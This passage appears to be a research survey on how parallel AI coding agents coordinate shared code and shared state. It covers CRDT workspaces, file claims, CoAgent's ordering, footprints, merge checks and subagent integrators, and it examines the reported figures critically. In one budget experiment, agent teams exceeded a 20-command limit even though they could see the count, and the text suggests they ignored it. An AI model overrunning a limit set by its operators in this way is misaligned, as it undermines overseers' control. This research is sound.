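Agents working in separate copies of the code can go minutes without seeing each other's changes. In Pugachev's CodeCRDT, all the agents write into one document, and a CRDT merges their edits within a fraction of a second. An "outliner" agent first writes the skeleton of a small web application, with TODO comments where code is missing. Up to five other agents then fill the gaps while watching the document change.

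To claim a gap, an agent writes its name next to the TODO, waits 50 milliseconds, and reads the entry again. If two agents claim the same gap at once, the CRDT keeps one of the names, and only that agent should proceed. The proof assumes that both claims have arrived before either agent checks. Pugachev reports that updates take a median of 50 milliseconds to arrive, and that the slowest 5% take more than 200 milliseconds, so two agents could occasionally both find their own name.

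He ran each of six tasks, such as a tic-tac-toe game and a registration form, 50 times with agents working in parallel and 50 times in sequence. Each of the 600 runs converged on a single document, as a CRDT guarantees.

Even so, the paper reports that about 5% to 10% of runs had semantic conflicts, such as mismatched types. This estimate comes from a manual inspection of only 60 runs, so it represents about three to six cases. The same sentence gives figures of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. Those can't be conflict rates for the same runs, because the overall rate would then be at least 20%. They add up to 100%, so they may be the shares of conflicts found in each type of task. Pugachev says that all 600 runs need to be examined.

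The paper's compiler results add to the doubt. Multiplying its error rates by its average program lengths gives about 7 TypeScript errors in a typical tic-tac-toe program written in parallel, and 43 to 72 in typical programs for the other tasks. Programs written in sequence had about 60 to 114. Some of these errors may be harmless, but if every mismatched type were a semantic conflict, the conflict rate would probably be far above 10%, with or without parallel work. Because nobody tested each agent's contribution alone, the study can't show which errors came from combining the contributions.

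Parallel agents that could see each other's edits didn't reliably finish sooner. They ranged from 21% faster to 39% slower, depending on the task. On the three tasks where they were slower, they also wrote 82% to 189% more code.

### Claiming files before writing them

Cho and Lee's AgentRoom also gives agents a shared set of files based on a CRDT. It adds tools that let an agent claim a file, announce its plans to the others, and see which agent has claimed which file. If two agents claim the same file, the second gets an error, but the software doesn't stop an agent from editing a file that another has claimed.

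The main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one task, building a financial ledger with at least 15 files. Another copy of the same model graded each program on a scale from 0 to 1. Cho and Lee later ran the programs and tried ten functions, such as creating an account and rejecting a transaction that doesn't balance.

| Arrangement | Average grade | Graded runs | Functions that worked, out of ten |
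|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in sequence: analysis, design, coding | 0.333 | 6 | 1.46 |
| Two agents in separate copies, files combined afterwards | 0.456 | 12 | 1.00 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 32 | 3.67 |
| Two agents with shared files | 0.575 | 11 | 4.91 |
| Shared files and instructions to coordinate | 0.588 | 7 | 4.70 |
| AgentRoom: shared files, instructions, claims and messages | 0.669 | 14 | 5.06 |

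All the arrangements except the single agent had about the same total computing time. The single agent had the same wall-clock time as each pair, so it had about half the computing time. AgentRoom scored 0.213 higher than separate copies, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003).

The separate copies are a weak baseline, however. Both agents attempted the whole task, and when they wrote files with the same name, the program that combined their work kept only the later one. One agent's main server file often silently replaced the other's, whereas Git would have stopped and reported a conflict. The comparison therefore doesn't show how AgentRoom would perform against agents that divide a task, work in separate worktrees and merge with Git.

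Cho and Lee conclude that the improvement comes from coordination, rather than from parallel work or the CRDT. The grades support this, but with so few runs, AgentRoom's lead over plain shared files could be chance. The counts of working functions don't support it, because sharing files raised the average from 1.00 to 4.91 and everything else in AgentRoom added only 0.15. There is better evidence that pairs abandoned fewer tasks. Across 12 combinations of model and task, single agents gave up early in 31% of runs, often after writing one file, compared with 5% for AgentRoom pairs.

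The paper also reports "0% semantic conflicts" in its main set of runs and contrasts this with CodeCRDT's 5% to 10%. It doesn't clearly define the term or describe how anyone searched for such conflicts. The closest measurement it lists counts how often a guard fired while the CRDT merged simultaneous edits, and such a guard would miss two functions that use incompatible data formats. The average AgentRoom program failed about half of the ten functions, and nobody determined how many of those failures came from parts that didn't fit together. If the claim refers to the 14 runs in the table, finding no conflicts would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

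At least one such conflict occurred outside the main set. In a Rust version of the ledger task, two agents defined the same four data types in two files with slightly different contents. Cho and Lee excluded this run from the Rust average as a "coordination artifact".

Cho and Lee report on their project page that their first result, a 3.82-fold improvement, was mistaken. It depended on a scoring program that rewarded more files and lines, one bad run by a single agent, and a bug that kept the agents from sharing edits at all.

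### How agents use ownership

The logs of a run with four agents show how claims can go wrong. Two agents announced within seconds of each other that they would write the files for data types and transactions. Each noticed the clash and gave up both files, so briefly nobody owned them. One of the two then took them back. Almost five minutes later it still hadn't created the transactions file, so another agent wrote it.

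In a run with three agents, one found that a faulty line in another agent's file was making all the tests fail. It corrected the line and apologised for touching the file. A strict lock would have blocked that repair. Across 65 runs, an average of 11% of the changed files were unclaimed, yet runs with unclaimed edits received slightly higher grades than runs without them (0.67 against 0.58). Claims seem to help agents divide the work at the start, but seem to matter less once the agents have to combine their parts.

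*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compares two ways to handle overlapping work: warning agents about a clash while they work, and planning ownership before they start. Planning succeeded in all nine scripted scenarios, warnings in four, and the baseline without either in one. Planning also reduced textual conflicts from 13 to none, while warnings left 12. In a test where live agents had to handle a change to a shared interface, Claude Opus 4.8 always succeeded with a plan and never with warnings alone. By the time a warning arrives, both agents have usually written the code it concerns. Planning avoids this only if the planner can predict which tasks will clash.

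### What each arrangement prevents

| Arrangement | Failures it prevents or reduces | Failures that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copies | Agents overwriting each other's unfinished work | Textual conflicts at the merge, and every kind of semantic conflict |
| Messages | Many textual conflicts, and some mismatched names and formats | Anything the agents don't mention, read too late or fail to act on |
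| Live shared files | Work based on an old version, if the agent looks again before it writes | Duplicate or incompatible code written at the same moment |
| File ownership | Two agents writing the same file | Conflicts between files, and claimed work that nobody does |

Another advantage of shared files is that every test run covers all the agents' current code. If one agent renames a helper while another is writing a call to it, the next test that reaches the call will fail, long before any merge. But a test can also fail because another agent is halfway through an edit, and the agent running the test then has to work out whether its own code caused the failure.

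None of these arrangements would reliably prevent the stale price in the cache example. With messages, agent A would have to realise that its cache affects any new code that changes prices, and B would have to read the warning before finishing the bulk update. In a shared workspace, B could see the cache only if A had already written it and B had a reason to open that file. The two obvious tests would still pass. File ownership would help least, since A would claim the existing file and B a new one. To prevent the fault, one agent would have to own every change to how the program writes prices, in any file, and neither has a reason to claim that until A thinks of adding a cache.

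## Experiments with agents that change shared state

When two code changes conflict, a team can repair the merged program before releasing it. An agent's change to a production database, a server's settings or a bank account takes effect at once, which often leaves no time for repairs. Nobody can recall a payment or an email. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, point out that Git gives programmers drafts, saved versions and easy rollback, which supply-chain operations, scheduling and incident response mostly lack.

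### A repair and a canary release

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded a failure of this kind on a live cluster run by Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines. Each service has a "deployment", settings that include which image (packaged version of the program) to run. A faulty update had left three services, including one called `geo`, on a bad image. Agent A had to find every affected deployment and restore the right image. Agent B had to prepare a canary release of `geo`, a second deployment that uses the same image and would later take a small share of the live traffic.

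| Step | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the deployments and finds three with the bad image | |
| 2 | | Reads `geo`'s image, which is still the bad one |
| 3 | | Creates the canary with that image |
| 4 | Restores the right image on the three services | |
| 5 | Sees the canary in a final check but treats it as outside the task | |

Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the right image, and if B had finished first, A would have found four bad deployments and repaired them all. The fault triggered no alarm because the canary wasn't running yet, and it would have reached customers only at the next release.

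This is write skew, as in the example of the two doctors on call. Giving the agents separate things to write would not have prevented it, because A changed only existing deployments and B only created a new one.

### Why copies and locks fit agents badly

Giving each agent its own copy of the cluster and merging the copies automatically afterwards would not have prevented the fault. A's copy would have contained three repaired services, and B's would have contained a canary with the bad image. No setting would have changed in both copies, so the merge would have succeeded. Lyu and colleagues compare this approach to "read committed", a weak database setting that hides other transactions' unfinished changes but doesn't check whether the data a transaction has read is still current. Snapshot isolation, which Git resembles more closely, is stronger but also allows this failure. Nor can anyone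 make a working copy of a live cluster with real customers and then merge it back.

Two-phase locking is one of two standard ways databases make transactions serializable. A transaction locks everything it reads or writes and keeps the locks until it finishes. An agent holds its locks for minutes, and it often starts by reading a whole cluster or repository, so it locks far more than it will change. In the canary case, A needed to change `geo` while B held a read lock on it, and B needed to add a deployment to the list while A held a read lock on that. Neither could continue, so the system had to stop B and undo its work.

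The other method, optimistic concurrency control, lets transactions run without locks. Before a transaction commits, the database checks whether anything it read has changed. If so, the transaction starts again, and an agent can lose minutes of work. The method also requires the system to keep changes private until the check, but an agent debugging a live cluster has to apply a change to find out what it does.

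### How CoAgent orders the work

Lyu and colleagues built a system, also called CoAgent, that relies on agents to judge whether a conflict matters and to repair their own work. It follows these rules:

1. Before the agents start, the system puts them in an order, such as A and then B. The final state must match what they would have produced by working one at a time in that order.
2. Agents act only through tools that declare which objects each call reads and writes.
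3. When an agent reads an object, the system hides any changes by agents later in the order.
4. Writes take effect immediately. If an earlier agent's write arrives after a later agent's, the system corrects the order.
5. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the system sends the later agent a notice with the new value. That agent decides whether the change matters and repairs only the steps that depended on it.

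In the canary case, the chosen order put A before B. When A repaired `geo`, the system notified B, and B corrected the canary's image with a single command. The rest of B's work was still valid. A didn't need to repair the canary, because in that order B creates it after A has finished.

Notices go only from earlier agents to later ones, because notices in both directions could keep the agents busy forever. Suppose x and y both start at 8, A has to set x to half of y, and B has to set y to half of x. If they act at the same time, both values become 4. If each agent were then notified of the other's change, both would halve their values again, and this would repeat forever. If A comes first, only B gets a notice. B changes y to 2 and stops, which gives the same result as running A and then B.

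The system sometimes has to undo a write to put writes in the correct order. Suppose a service has 4 running copies, and A should double that number before B adds 2. If B acts first, the number rises to 6. When A's change arrives, the system undoes B's, doubles 4 to 8, and adds the 2 again to reach 10. Doubling 6 would have given 12. If B had instead set the number to 6 regardless of its old value, the system would record A's late change without applying it, because B's value would replace the result anyway.

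Each tool therefore has to prepare its own undo step. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first saves the contents. Some actions, such as payments and emails, have no undo step, so the system holds them back until every earlier agent has finished.

Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that the result is serializable. The proof assumes that each agent would succeed working alone, that the tools declare everything they touch, and that an agent that receives a notice correctly judges what it affects.

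### Correctness, time and cost

The researchers tested CoAgent on ten pairs of tasks, five from a simulated office and five from a live cluster. They ran each pair ten times with each method, using an inexpensive model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The table gives averages for the ten pairs and the results from a single run of the canary case with each method.

| Method | Average speed | Average tokens | Canary case | Canary correct? |
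|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1× | 1× | 50.2 s | Yes |
| Both at once, no coordination | About 1.5× | About 1× | 31.8 s | No |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | Above 1× | 53.1 s | Yes |
| Optimistic concurrency control | 0.93× | 1.83× | 63.7 s | Yes |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | 32.8 s | Yes |

Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended in a state that could have resulted from running the two agents one after the other, in either order. CoAgent's success rate was within about 5 percentage points of the rate for agents run one at a time. In five of its 100 trials, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered. Locking caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per trial, and optimistic control caused an average of 0.95 restarts. In the canary case, B repaired its work in 6.4 seconds under CoAgent but took about 29 seconds to redo it under optimistic control.

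The researchers wrote the second task in each pair to conflict with the first, so the 13% is not an estimate for ordinary work. They also tested only two agents at a time.

Ordinary database methods did better in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*. Optimistic control, which checks for changed data at commit, did not detectably increase token use on most workloads and increased it by about 8% on one. Locking used at most 1.6 times as many tokens as no protection with GPT-4o, and 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another test, the extra tokens rose in proportion to the share of attempts that had to restart, so a restart rate of 10% added about 11%. Optimistic control therefore adds few tokens when agents seldom collide, whereas Lyu and colleagues chose tasks on which agents collide nearly every time. However, on a workload with an editor and a reviewer,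 both methods dropped the reviewer's update in every session.

In the same paper, the rate of collisions depended heavily on the design of the system. When three agents shared a workspace, 90 of 100 sessions contained a stale read, in which an agent read a value that another write then replaced. There were none in 500 sessions without shared data. There were also none in the 600 public logs of agent teams that the author's software could analyse, but few of those logs contained the kind of shared state that makes a stale read possible. The author doesn't offer any of these figures as a general rate, but did reproduce a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance.

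A stale read can also be harmless. The author compared the decisions agents made from stale values with those they made when given the up-to-date value. An agent reviewing a shared document decided differently in all 43 cases, and an agent resolving a support ticket as an engineer did so in 18 of 33. An editor agent that wrote a definition without relying on the old text made the same decision in all 100 cases.

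### Recording what each agent relied on

CoAgent can send a notice only if it has a record of what each agent has read. Mraz and colleagues define a task's footprint as the record of everything the task reads and writes. The footprint covers the agent's own context and files, the plan of the program that coordinates the agents, and outside systems such as databases. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes.

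They illustrate the idea with `providing_args`, an outdated attribute in Django:

| | Refactoring agent | Debugging agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Searches for uses of `providing_args` and finds none | Finds the definition of `providing_args` |
| Writes | Deletes the definition | Adds code that uses it |

The agents edit different files, so Git merges their changes cleanly, but the merged program refers to an attribute that no longer exists. Their footprints overlap even though their edits do not. The debugging agent read a definition that the refactoring agent deleted, and the refactoring agent relied on the attribute having no uses, but the debugging agent added one. To detect the second conflict, the footprint has to include the refactoring agent's search for uses, since that search returned no files to list. A coordinating program could then have one agent revise its work before either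 change took effect.

Footprints would also help after a task fails, because the coordinator would have to repeat only the tasks that read its results. But footprints need the right level of detail to avoid false alarms, and Mraz and colleagues leave open whether to track files, functions or interfaces.

Their experiment shows why dependencies matter, but it doesn't test footprints. It used four coding tasks, with five runs for each setup. On one task, removing `providing_args` from Django, a parallel plan that ignored shared data took about 40% less time than a sequential one but produced errors. The researchers showed the failed plan to the planning agent, which used it, rather than a record made during the work, to add the missing dependencies. The new plan worked and was 1.23 times as fast as the sequential one.

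Making a complete record is difficult. *S-Bus*, which reconstructs agents' reads automatically, captured only 26.1% of them on one workload. CoAgent instead blocks every action that doesn't go through a declared tool. Because this rules out the ordinary command line, a second agent builds new tools on request. Over 71 cluster tasks, it built 25 tools, and the working agent completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent that used the command line. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain to the growing set of tools, which helped the agent see what to check next. The restriction therefore need not make an agent less capable, but the result does not show that every tool declared everything it touched.

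### Whether the reasons for an action still hold

An agent's decision often depends on more than the data in one database. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that orders supplies after reading the stock level, a vendor's certificate, a spending policy and a manager's approval. While the agent prepares the order, the issuer may revoke the certificate, the company may change the policy, or the manager may withdraw the approval. A serializable database protects the stock level but doesn't track the other three, so it can accept an order that should no longer go through.

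Revoking a certificate doesn't alter its file, so the system can't detect a revocation by checking that the file is unchanged. It has to ask the issuer whether the certificate is still valid, but the issuer could revoke it just after answering. One of He and Yu's solutions is a reservation, in which the issuer promises to keep its answer valid until the database has safely stored the order.

They define two guarantees. Under "cognitive serializability", every value the agent saw must still hold at one common moment and stay valid until the action is final. The weaker guarantee allows values to change, provided that the action is acceptable under all the current values together. Suppose the agent wants to spend 50, and the policy caps total spending:

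| Already committed | Cap | Total with the order | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 70 | Yes |
| 45 | 100 | 95 | Yes |
| 20 | 80 | 70 | Yes |
| 45 | 80 | 95 | No |

The first row shows what the agent saw. Either change alone leaves the order within the cap, so two separate checks would pass if each used the old value of the other number. Only a check that uses both new values shows that the order exceeds the cap.

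He and Yu report that their prototype handled all 28 scripted test cases correctly, but one case contradicts this. In that case, an order for 60 is submitted when 45 is already committed and the cap is 80. The prototype approved the order every time, and He and Yu count this as correct on the grounds that 60 + 45 is no more than 80, but the sum is 105. The distinction between the two guarantees is still useful, but this test can't show that the prototype enforces the weaker one.

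The longer an agent pauses, the more likely its reasons for acting are to become outdated. *BEGIN AI TRANSACTION* (Mozafari, 2026) describes an agent that collects evidence about a vendor, saves it, and waits for a person's approval. Meanwhile, staff tighten the policy and change what a tool's risk score means. One branch of the work then resumes with the old findings while another uses the updated tool, and the final report combines their results. Mozafari examined 100 popular projects built with LangGraph, a framework for such agents. Of the 54 that could save and resume work, four had no visible protection against this kind of change. He didn't find that such a change had caused a failure in any of them.

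In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) deliberately changed a fact in each of ten runs of a telephone-support benchmark, after the agent had read it but before the agent acted on it. Software that checked the agent's action against current policy let all ten outdated actions through, while software that also compared what the agent had read with the current data stopped all ten.

In 15 other runs, something undid the agent's change after it had taken effect. Agents without monitoring treated the job as finished, and their average score was 0. When the software detected the reversal and sent one message, the agent repeated the change in all 15 runs. These tests covered only five tasks, each run five times, and can't show how often such events happen on their own.

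### A shared budget

Heng tested a limit of 20 commands that applied to a whole team rather than to any one agent. The test used TeamBench, a benchmark in which a planner, an executor and a verifier work together. All the agents used GPT-6 Sol, and Heng ran each arrangement five times.

| Arrangement | Runs over the limit | Commands used |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Team that could see the live count | 4 of 5 | Median of 29 |
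| Software that refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 | 20 in every run |
| Fixed quotas: 14 for the executor, 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 | At most 20 |

Seeing the count made the teams use fewer commands, but most still exceeded the limit. Heng says this happened because no agent was responsible for the limit. As in the overdraft example, separate checks can't protect a shared total. But that doesn't fully explain the result, because these teams could see the total. They may have ignored the limit or put the task first.

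Five runs are too few to estimate how often a team that sees the count will exceed the limit. The results with zero violations are more reliable, because software that refuses the 21st command makes a violation impossible. Enforcing the limit also didn't lower the teams' average progress on the task. Quotas for each agent, a form of escrow, worked as well for this simple budget, although one agent couldn't use another's spare commands.

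Enforcement works only if the software counts the right thing. Heng's first version, tested in 27 runs, made no difference because it tracked a number that the task already kept within bounds. Meanwhile, the teams ran 22 to 67 shell commands, although the limit was 20.

### Contradictions between mappings

In another experiment, Heng asked agents to match terms across several catalogues about academic conferences. One agent call handled each pair of catalogues, and a program then combined the links. Suppose catalogue 1 contains both "Author" and the narrower term "Author of paper", and three calls produce these links:

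| Catalogues | Link |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | "Author" is the same as "Writer" |
| 2 and 3 | "Writer" is the same as "Contributor" |
| 3 and 1 | "Contributor" is the same as "Author of paper" |

Each link looks reasonable, but together they make "Author" the same as "Author of paper", although they are different terms in catalogue 1. The fault isn't visible in any one pair of catalogues.

Heng chose 40 tasks whose candidate links contained a hidden conflict of this kind. The table shows how many conflicts remained and the average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right links and avoiding wrong ones.

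| Arrangement | Tasks with a conflict left | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that saw all the catalogues | 0 of 40 | 0.803 |
| Separate calls, no check | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| Separate calls, each pair checked | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| Separate calls, whole network checked | 0 of 40 | 0.774 |

Pairwise checks found none of the nine conflicts. The whole-network check found all nine and raised no false alarms on 20 tasks without a conflict. With only 40 tasks, the true rate for separate calls could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 38%, and it applies only to tasks that already contain a possible conflict. Outside the experiment, Heng found such conflicts in 23 of 45 sets of links that automatic matching systems produced for a public competition between 2018 and 2024.

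The drop in F1 came from the repairs. The check could identify a faulty chain but not the wrong link in it, so the software reported the chain to every agent call involved. Each call deleted its own link. Together they deleted 47 links to resolve nine conflicts, although one well-chosen deletion per conflict would have been enough.

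## Trials of checks on the combined result

A merge queue reruns a project's existing tests on the combined program, so it finds only the faults those tests cover. Researchers have tried to find more by generating new tests for each merge, tracing how one change affects the other, testing different subsets of the changes, and having an agent combine them.

### Tests generated for the merge

SAM, a tool that Da Silva and colleagues built for Java, starts after Git has merged two changes cleanly. It works in four steps:

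1. It looks for methods, constructors and fields that both sides changed, and stops if there are none.
2. It builds the base, both changed versions and the merged program.
3. Test generators call the code of each changed version with invented inputs and turn the results into tests, so each test records something that version does.
4. SAM runs every test on all four versions and warns the developer if the results fit one of two patterns.

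| What the merge lost | Base | Left | Right | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New behaviour from Left (or, with the columns swapped, from Right) | Fails | Passes | Either | Fails |
| Behaviour that the base and both changes shared | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

These patterns apply the 1989 condition for a safe merge to one input at a time. The second pattern fits the earlier example, in which a program had two calls that tidied the spaces in a text and two developers each deleted a different one. A test could clean a text containing a double space and check that none is left. It would pass on the original program and on each developer's version, but fail on the merged program.

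The first pattern covers new features. SAM also runs each test on the base, so it can detect a merge that breaks a new feature. Xia and colleagues' formula, applied literally, would usually miss such a break.

Da Silva and colleagues tried SAM on 85 pairs of changes from 51 merges in open-source Java projects. Of these pairs, 28 interfered, and SAM's best setup detected nine (32%). *Detecção de Conflitos Semânticos com Testes Gerados por LLM* (Barbosa, Borba and Da Silva, 2025) counts 29 interfering pairs in the same sample and reports three false alarms alongside the nine detections, so one warning in four was wrong.

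That proportion depends on how common conflicts are, and a third of the pairs in this sample interfered. The check raised three false alarms among about 57 sound pairs, a rate of about 5%. If a team ran the same check on 1,000 merges of which only 1% conflicted, it would get about three correct warnings and 50 false ones.

SAM missed most conflicts because the generators did not create the right objects or check the right values. Even when the generators just had to detect that one change had altered the program's behaviour, the best one found only 53% of the reported differences.

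The first step also excludes many conflicts. In the price service, a test could read a price, run a bulk update and read the price again. This test fails on the base, passes on B's version and fails on the merged program, so it fits the first pattern. But SAM would never generate it, because agents A and B did not change any of the same methods. SAM would probably also have skipped the 39 test conflicts that Shen and colleagues could explain, since all came from edits to different parts of a program.

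### Tests written by a language model

Barbosa and colleagues added Code Llama 70B, an open language model from early 2024, to SAM as another test generator. They gave it the code of each method that both sides had changed, sometimes with a summary of the two changes. Warnings still depended on SAM's patterns. The table covers the 79 pairs of changes that were still available, 29 of which interfered. The times are averages calculated from whole-sample totals.

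| Test generator | Conflicts detected | False alarms | Time per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | 5 | 1 | 5 minutes |
| Differential EvoSuite, which looks for differences between two versions | 6 | 0 | 1.5 minutes |
| Code Llama, best single run | 3 | 0 | 17 minutes |
| Code Llama, eight runs with different settings | 5 | 0 | 101 minutes |

The paper concludes that the model outperformed EvoSuite, but its table shows that the two tied and that the model took about 20 times as long. None of the five detections was a false alarm, which is encouraging, but five are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

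The model found one conflict that all the other generators had missed, which raises the combined total to 10 of 29. Both sides had added entries to the same list. The model's test checked for the 23 entries in one version, but the other version had 21 and the merged list matched neither. This meets the definition of interference, but the two developers may have wanted a list with both sets of additions.

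In the model's best run, only about 7% of some 8,600 tests compiled. Current models write much more reliable code, so the trial is weak evidence of how many conflicts they would find.

### Tracing one change into the other

Static analysis examines code without running it, so it doesn't depend on choosing the right input. For the information-flow check described earlier, Barros Filho and Borba marked each developer's lines in the merged program and ran JOANA, a tool for finding leaks of secret data. They found a flow between the two developers' lines in about 64% of the merges they evaluated, but only 15 of the 35 flagged merges they inspected contained real interference. They did not inspect the unflagged merges, so the number of missed conflicts is unknown.

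De Jesus and colleagues also analyse the merged program with each side's lines marked, but they look for four kinds of connection:

| Analysis | What it looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data flow | One side's line uses a value that the other side's line computed | Left adds a discount to a total, and Right uses the total to calculate an average |
| Control dependence | One side's condition decides whether the other side's line runs | Left makes text cleaning conditional, and Right adds a step to the cleaning |
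| Override | Both sides set the same variable, so one value replaces the other | Left and Right each add a line that sets the shipping fee |
| Confluence | Values from both sides meet in the same line | Left changes the price, Right changes the shipping fee, and an old line adds them |

The last example shows why such tools raise many false alarms. The new total depends on both changes, as everyone would expect.

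*RefFilter* (Lira, Borba and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce false alarms by ignoring refactorings, which are edits that only reorganise code. In its example, two edits change a method that calculates a final price. One moves the tax calculation into its own method without changing the result, and the other changes the discount. Static analysis reports a data flow between the two edits, although they work together correctly. RefFilter uses two other programs to recognise refactorings, and discards a warning if all of one edit's lines in it belong to refactorings.

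This removed nearly 32% of the false alarms on 99 merges for which researchers had already determined whether the changes interfered. It also discarded some correct warnings, but the increase in missed conflicts was not statistically significant.

Changes that preserve behaviour on their own can still interfere with each other, although Lira and colleagues justify the filter by arguing that interference occurs only when a change alters behaviour. In the example with the two calls that tidied spaces, deleting either call left the program's behaviour unchanged, but deleting both broke it. Agent A's cache also leaves every result the same in A's own version. The filter is therefore safe only if the refactorings it recognises, such as moving code into a new method, rarely cause such failures.

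A data-flow analysis of the whole price service could flag the stale prices, because B's function writes to the database and A's new line reads from it. But it would also flag any other pair of changes in which one writes data the other reads. In a program built around one database, that could be a large share of all pairs.

### Finding and repairing broken references

Towqir and colleagues use a detector called Bucond to find build conflicts without compiling the merged program. It compares the base version with both changed versions and looks for 57 patterns, such as one side renaming a method while the other adds a call to the old name.

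Their repair tool, BuCoR, then tries two methods. The first looks at how the developer who changed a definition updated the existing code that used it, and makes the same edits to the other developer's new code. It proposed repairs for 28 of the 88 conflicts in the trial, and 21 matched what the developers had done. The second applies 16 general rules, such as replacing an old name with the new one. It proposed repairs for 51 conflicts, of which 20 matched. Together, the methods proposed repairs for 65 conflicts, of which 34 matched, so a team would still have to review every proposal.

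### Choosing which edits to merge

A coordinator can test several combinations of the edits and keep the best, without looking for the cause of a conflict. Li and colleagues, who proved what share of the separate gains a coordinator can always keep, tried this on seven small programs. Each had three faulty modules, with one agent assigned to each. In six of the programs, either of two neighbouring modules could do a job that had to be done exactly once, such as applying a coupon discount. The researchers ran each program three times with Claude Haiku 4.5 and once with Claude Sonnet 5. In 11 of the 28 runs, two agents' first edits conflicted.

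| Arrangement | Solved, of 11 runs with a conflict | Solved, of 17 runs without |
|---|---|---|
| Merge all edits | 0 | 17 |
| Merge all edits if the result fails fewer checks than before | 1 | 17 |
| Merge the best compatible set | 11 | 17 |
| Merge the best compatible set or all edits, whichever fails fewer checks | 11 | 17 |
| One agent edits the modules in turn | 11 | 15 |
| One agent edits the whole program | 11 | 17 |

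Merging every edit failed to fix an invoice program that started with 21 failed checks. In the first round, two agents each added the discount, so the program applied it twice and still failed five checks. In later rounds, the agents repeatedly removed or added the discount at the same time, so five checks kept failing. A coordinator that could merge either all the edits or only a compatible set of them also left five failures after the first round. In the second round, it tested the two removals separately, accepted only one, and fixed the program.

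However, a single agent also solved all 28 runs, usually in one call. With Haiku, it had about a quarter of the input cost and about a third of the estimated completion time of the two arrangements that selected compatible edits. Under a tight budget, merging everything solved 12 of 21 runs, while selecting compatible edits solved only eight because testing the combinations used up part of the budget.

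Parallel work saved time on larger programs. With 32 modules, the estimated time fell from 15.3 minutes for one agent to 4.1 minutes for agents working in parallel, at about twice the input cost. If each stage of testing took five minutes, the coordinator would be only 1.3 times as fast as the single agent. None of these larger tasks produced a conflict, so they measure the overhead of checking but not its benefit.

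A harder set of 48 runs used programs with five or ten connected modules. The researchers ran Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, and allowed three rounds of edits.

| Arrangement | Average number of failed checks |
|---|---|
| Before any edits | 34.38 |
| Merge all edits | 20.02 |
| Merge a compatible set | 6.17 |
| Merge a compatible set or all edits, whichever fails fewer checks | 6.29 |
| One agent, limited to one module per call | 12.27 |
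| One agent, editing several files per call with up to twice the tokens | 20.52 |

Selecting the compatible set did better than the full merge in the first round of 47 of the 48 runs. But no parallel arrangement completely repaired any program. The last row is also a weak comparison, because the software often could not read the single agent's output.

Selecting only compatible edits sometimes discards useful work. In each of another 12 runs, merging all the edits produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains, so keeping them all was the best choice.

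These results come from unusually favourable conditions. The coordinator knew the dependencies in advance and could also run checks hidden from the agents. An ordinary project has no hidden set of checks that defines a correct program.

### An agent as integrator

In many coding products, a main agent hands out tasks to subagents and combines their work. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, published in November 2026, compared this arrangement with a single agent on two benchmarks that require building a whole program. In ProgramBench, an agent rebuilds an existing program and can run the original to compare results. In NL2Repo, it writes a Python library from a written description. The researchers drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and scored the programs on hidden tests.

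| Benchmark | Model | One agent, tests passed | With subagents | Gain in points | Cost compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 1.2 | 3.2× |
| ProgramBench | GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 1.5 | 3.1× |
| ProgramBench | GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 4.7 | 2.6× |
| NL2Repo | GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 2.9 | 3.8× |

Scores from two runs of the same arrangement on one ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average, more than any of these gains. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a single task accounted for 2.5 of the 4.7 points gained, and the median gain was 1.5 points. A single agent did as well or better at equal cost.

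The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol barely measure how well an agent combines parallel changes. In one set of 30 ProgramBench runs, the main agent started 331 subagents, but only two wrote any of the program's code. The rest examined the original program, so most of the extra cost went to checking. With GPT-6.1 Sol, subagents wrote 42% to 72% of the final code on four hard tasks, which gave the main agent more to integrate.

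In some runs, the integrator missed faults in the combined program. On quinn, a networking library, one GPT-6.1 Sol subagent wrote a module that made every client call wait 30 seconds. The main agent delivered the program with that fault, and it passed 68.4% of the tests, while a single agent's program passed 96.7%. On the programming language Lua, the main agent wrote the core and assigned the nine standard libraries to subagents. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of running functions, but no agent had the task of providing it. The missing access accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent's program passed.

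An integrator can also fail on textual conflicts. In another run, a new group of agents took over a program that a single agent had written in one file of 7,455 lines. While merging a subagent's work into that file, they left Git's conflict markers in the code, so the final program did not build and scored zero. *Merge-Bench* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) tested models on 7,938 textual conflicts from 1,439 repositories, using the developers' own resolutions as the correct answers. The best models resolved fewer than 60% correctly. Those models included Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, so current models may do better.

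### Why rechecking missed the damage

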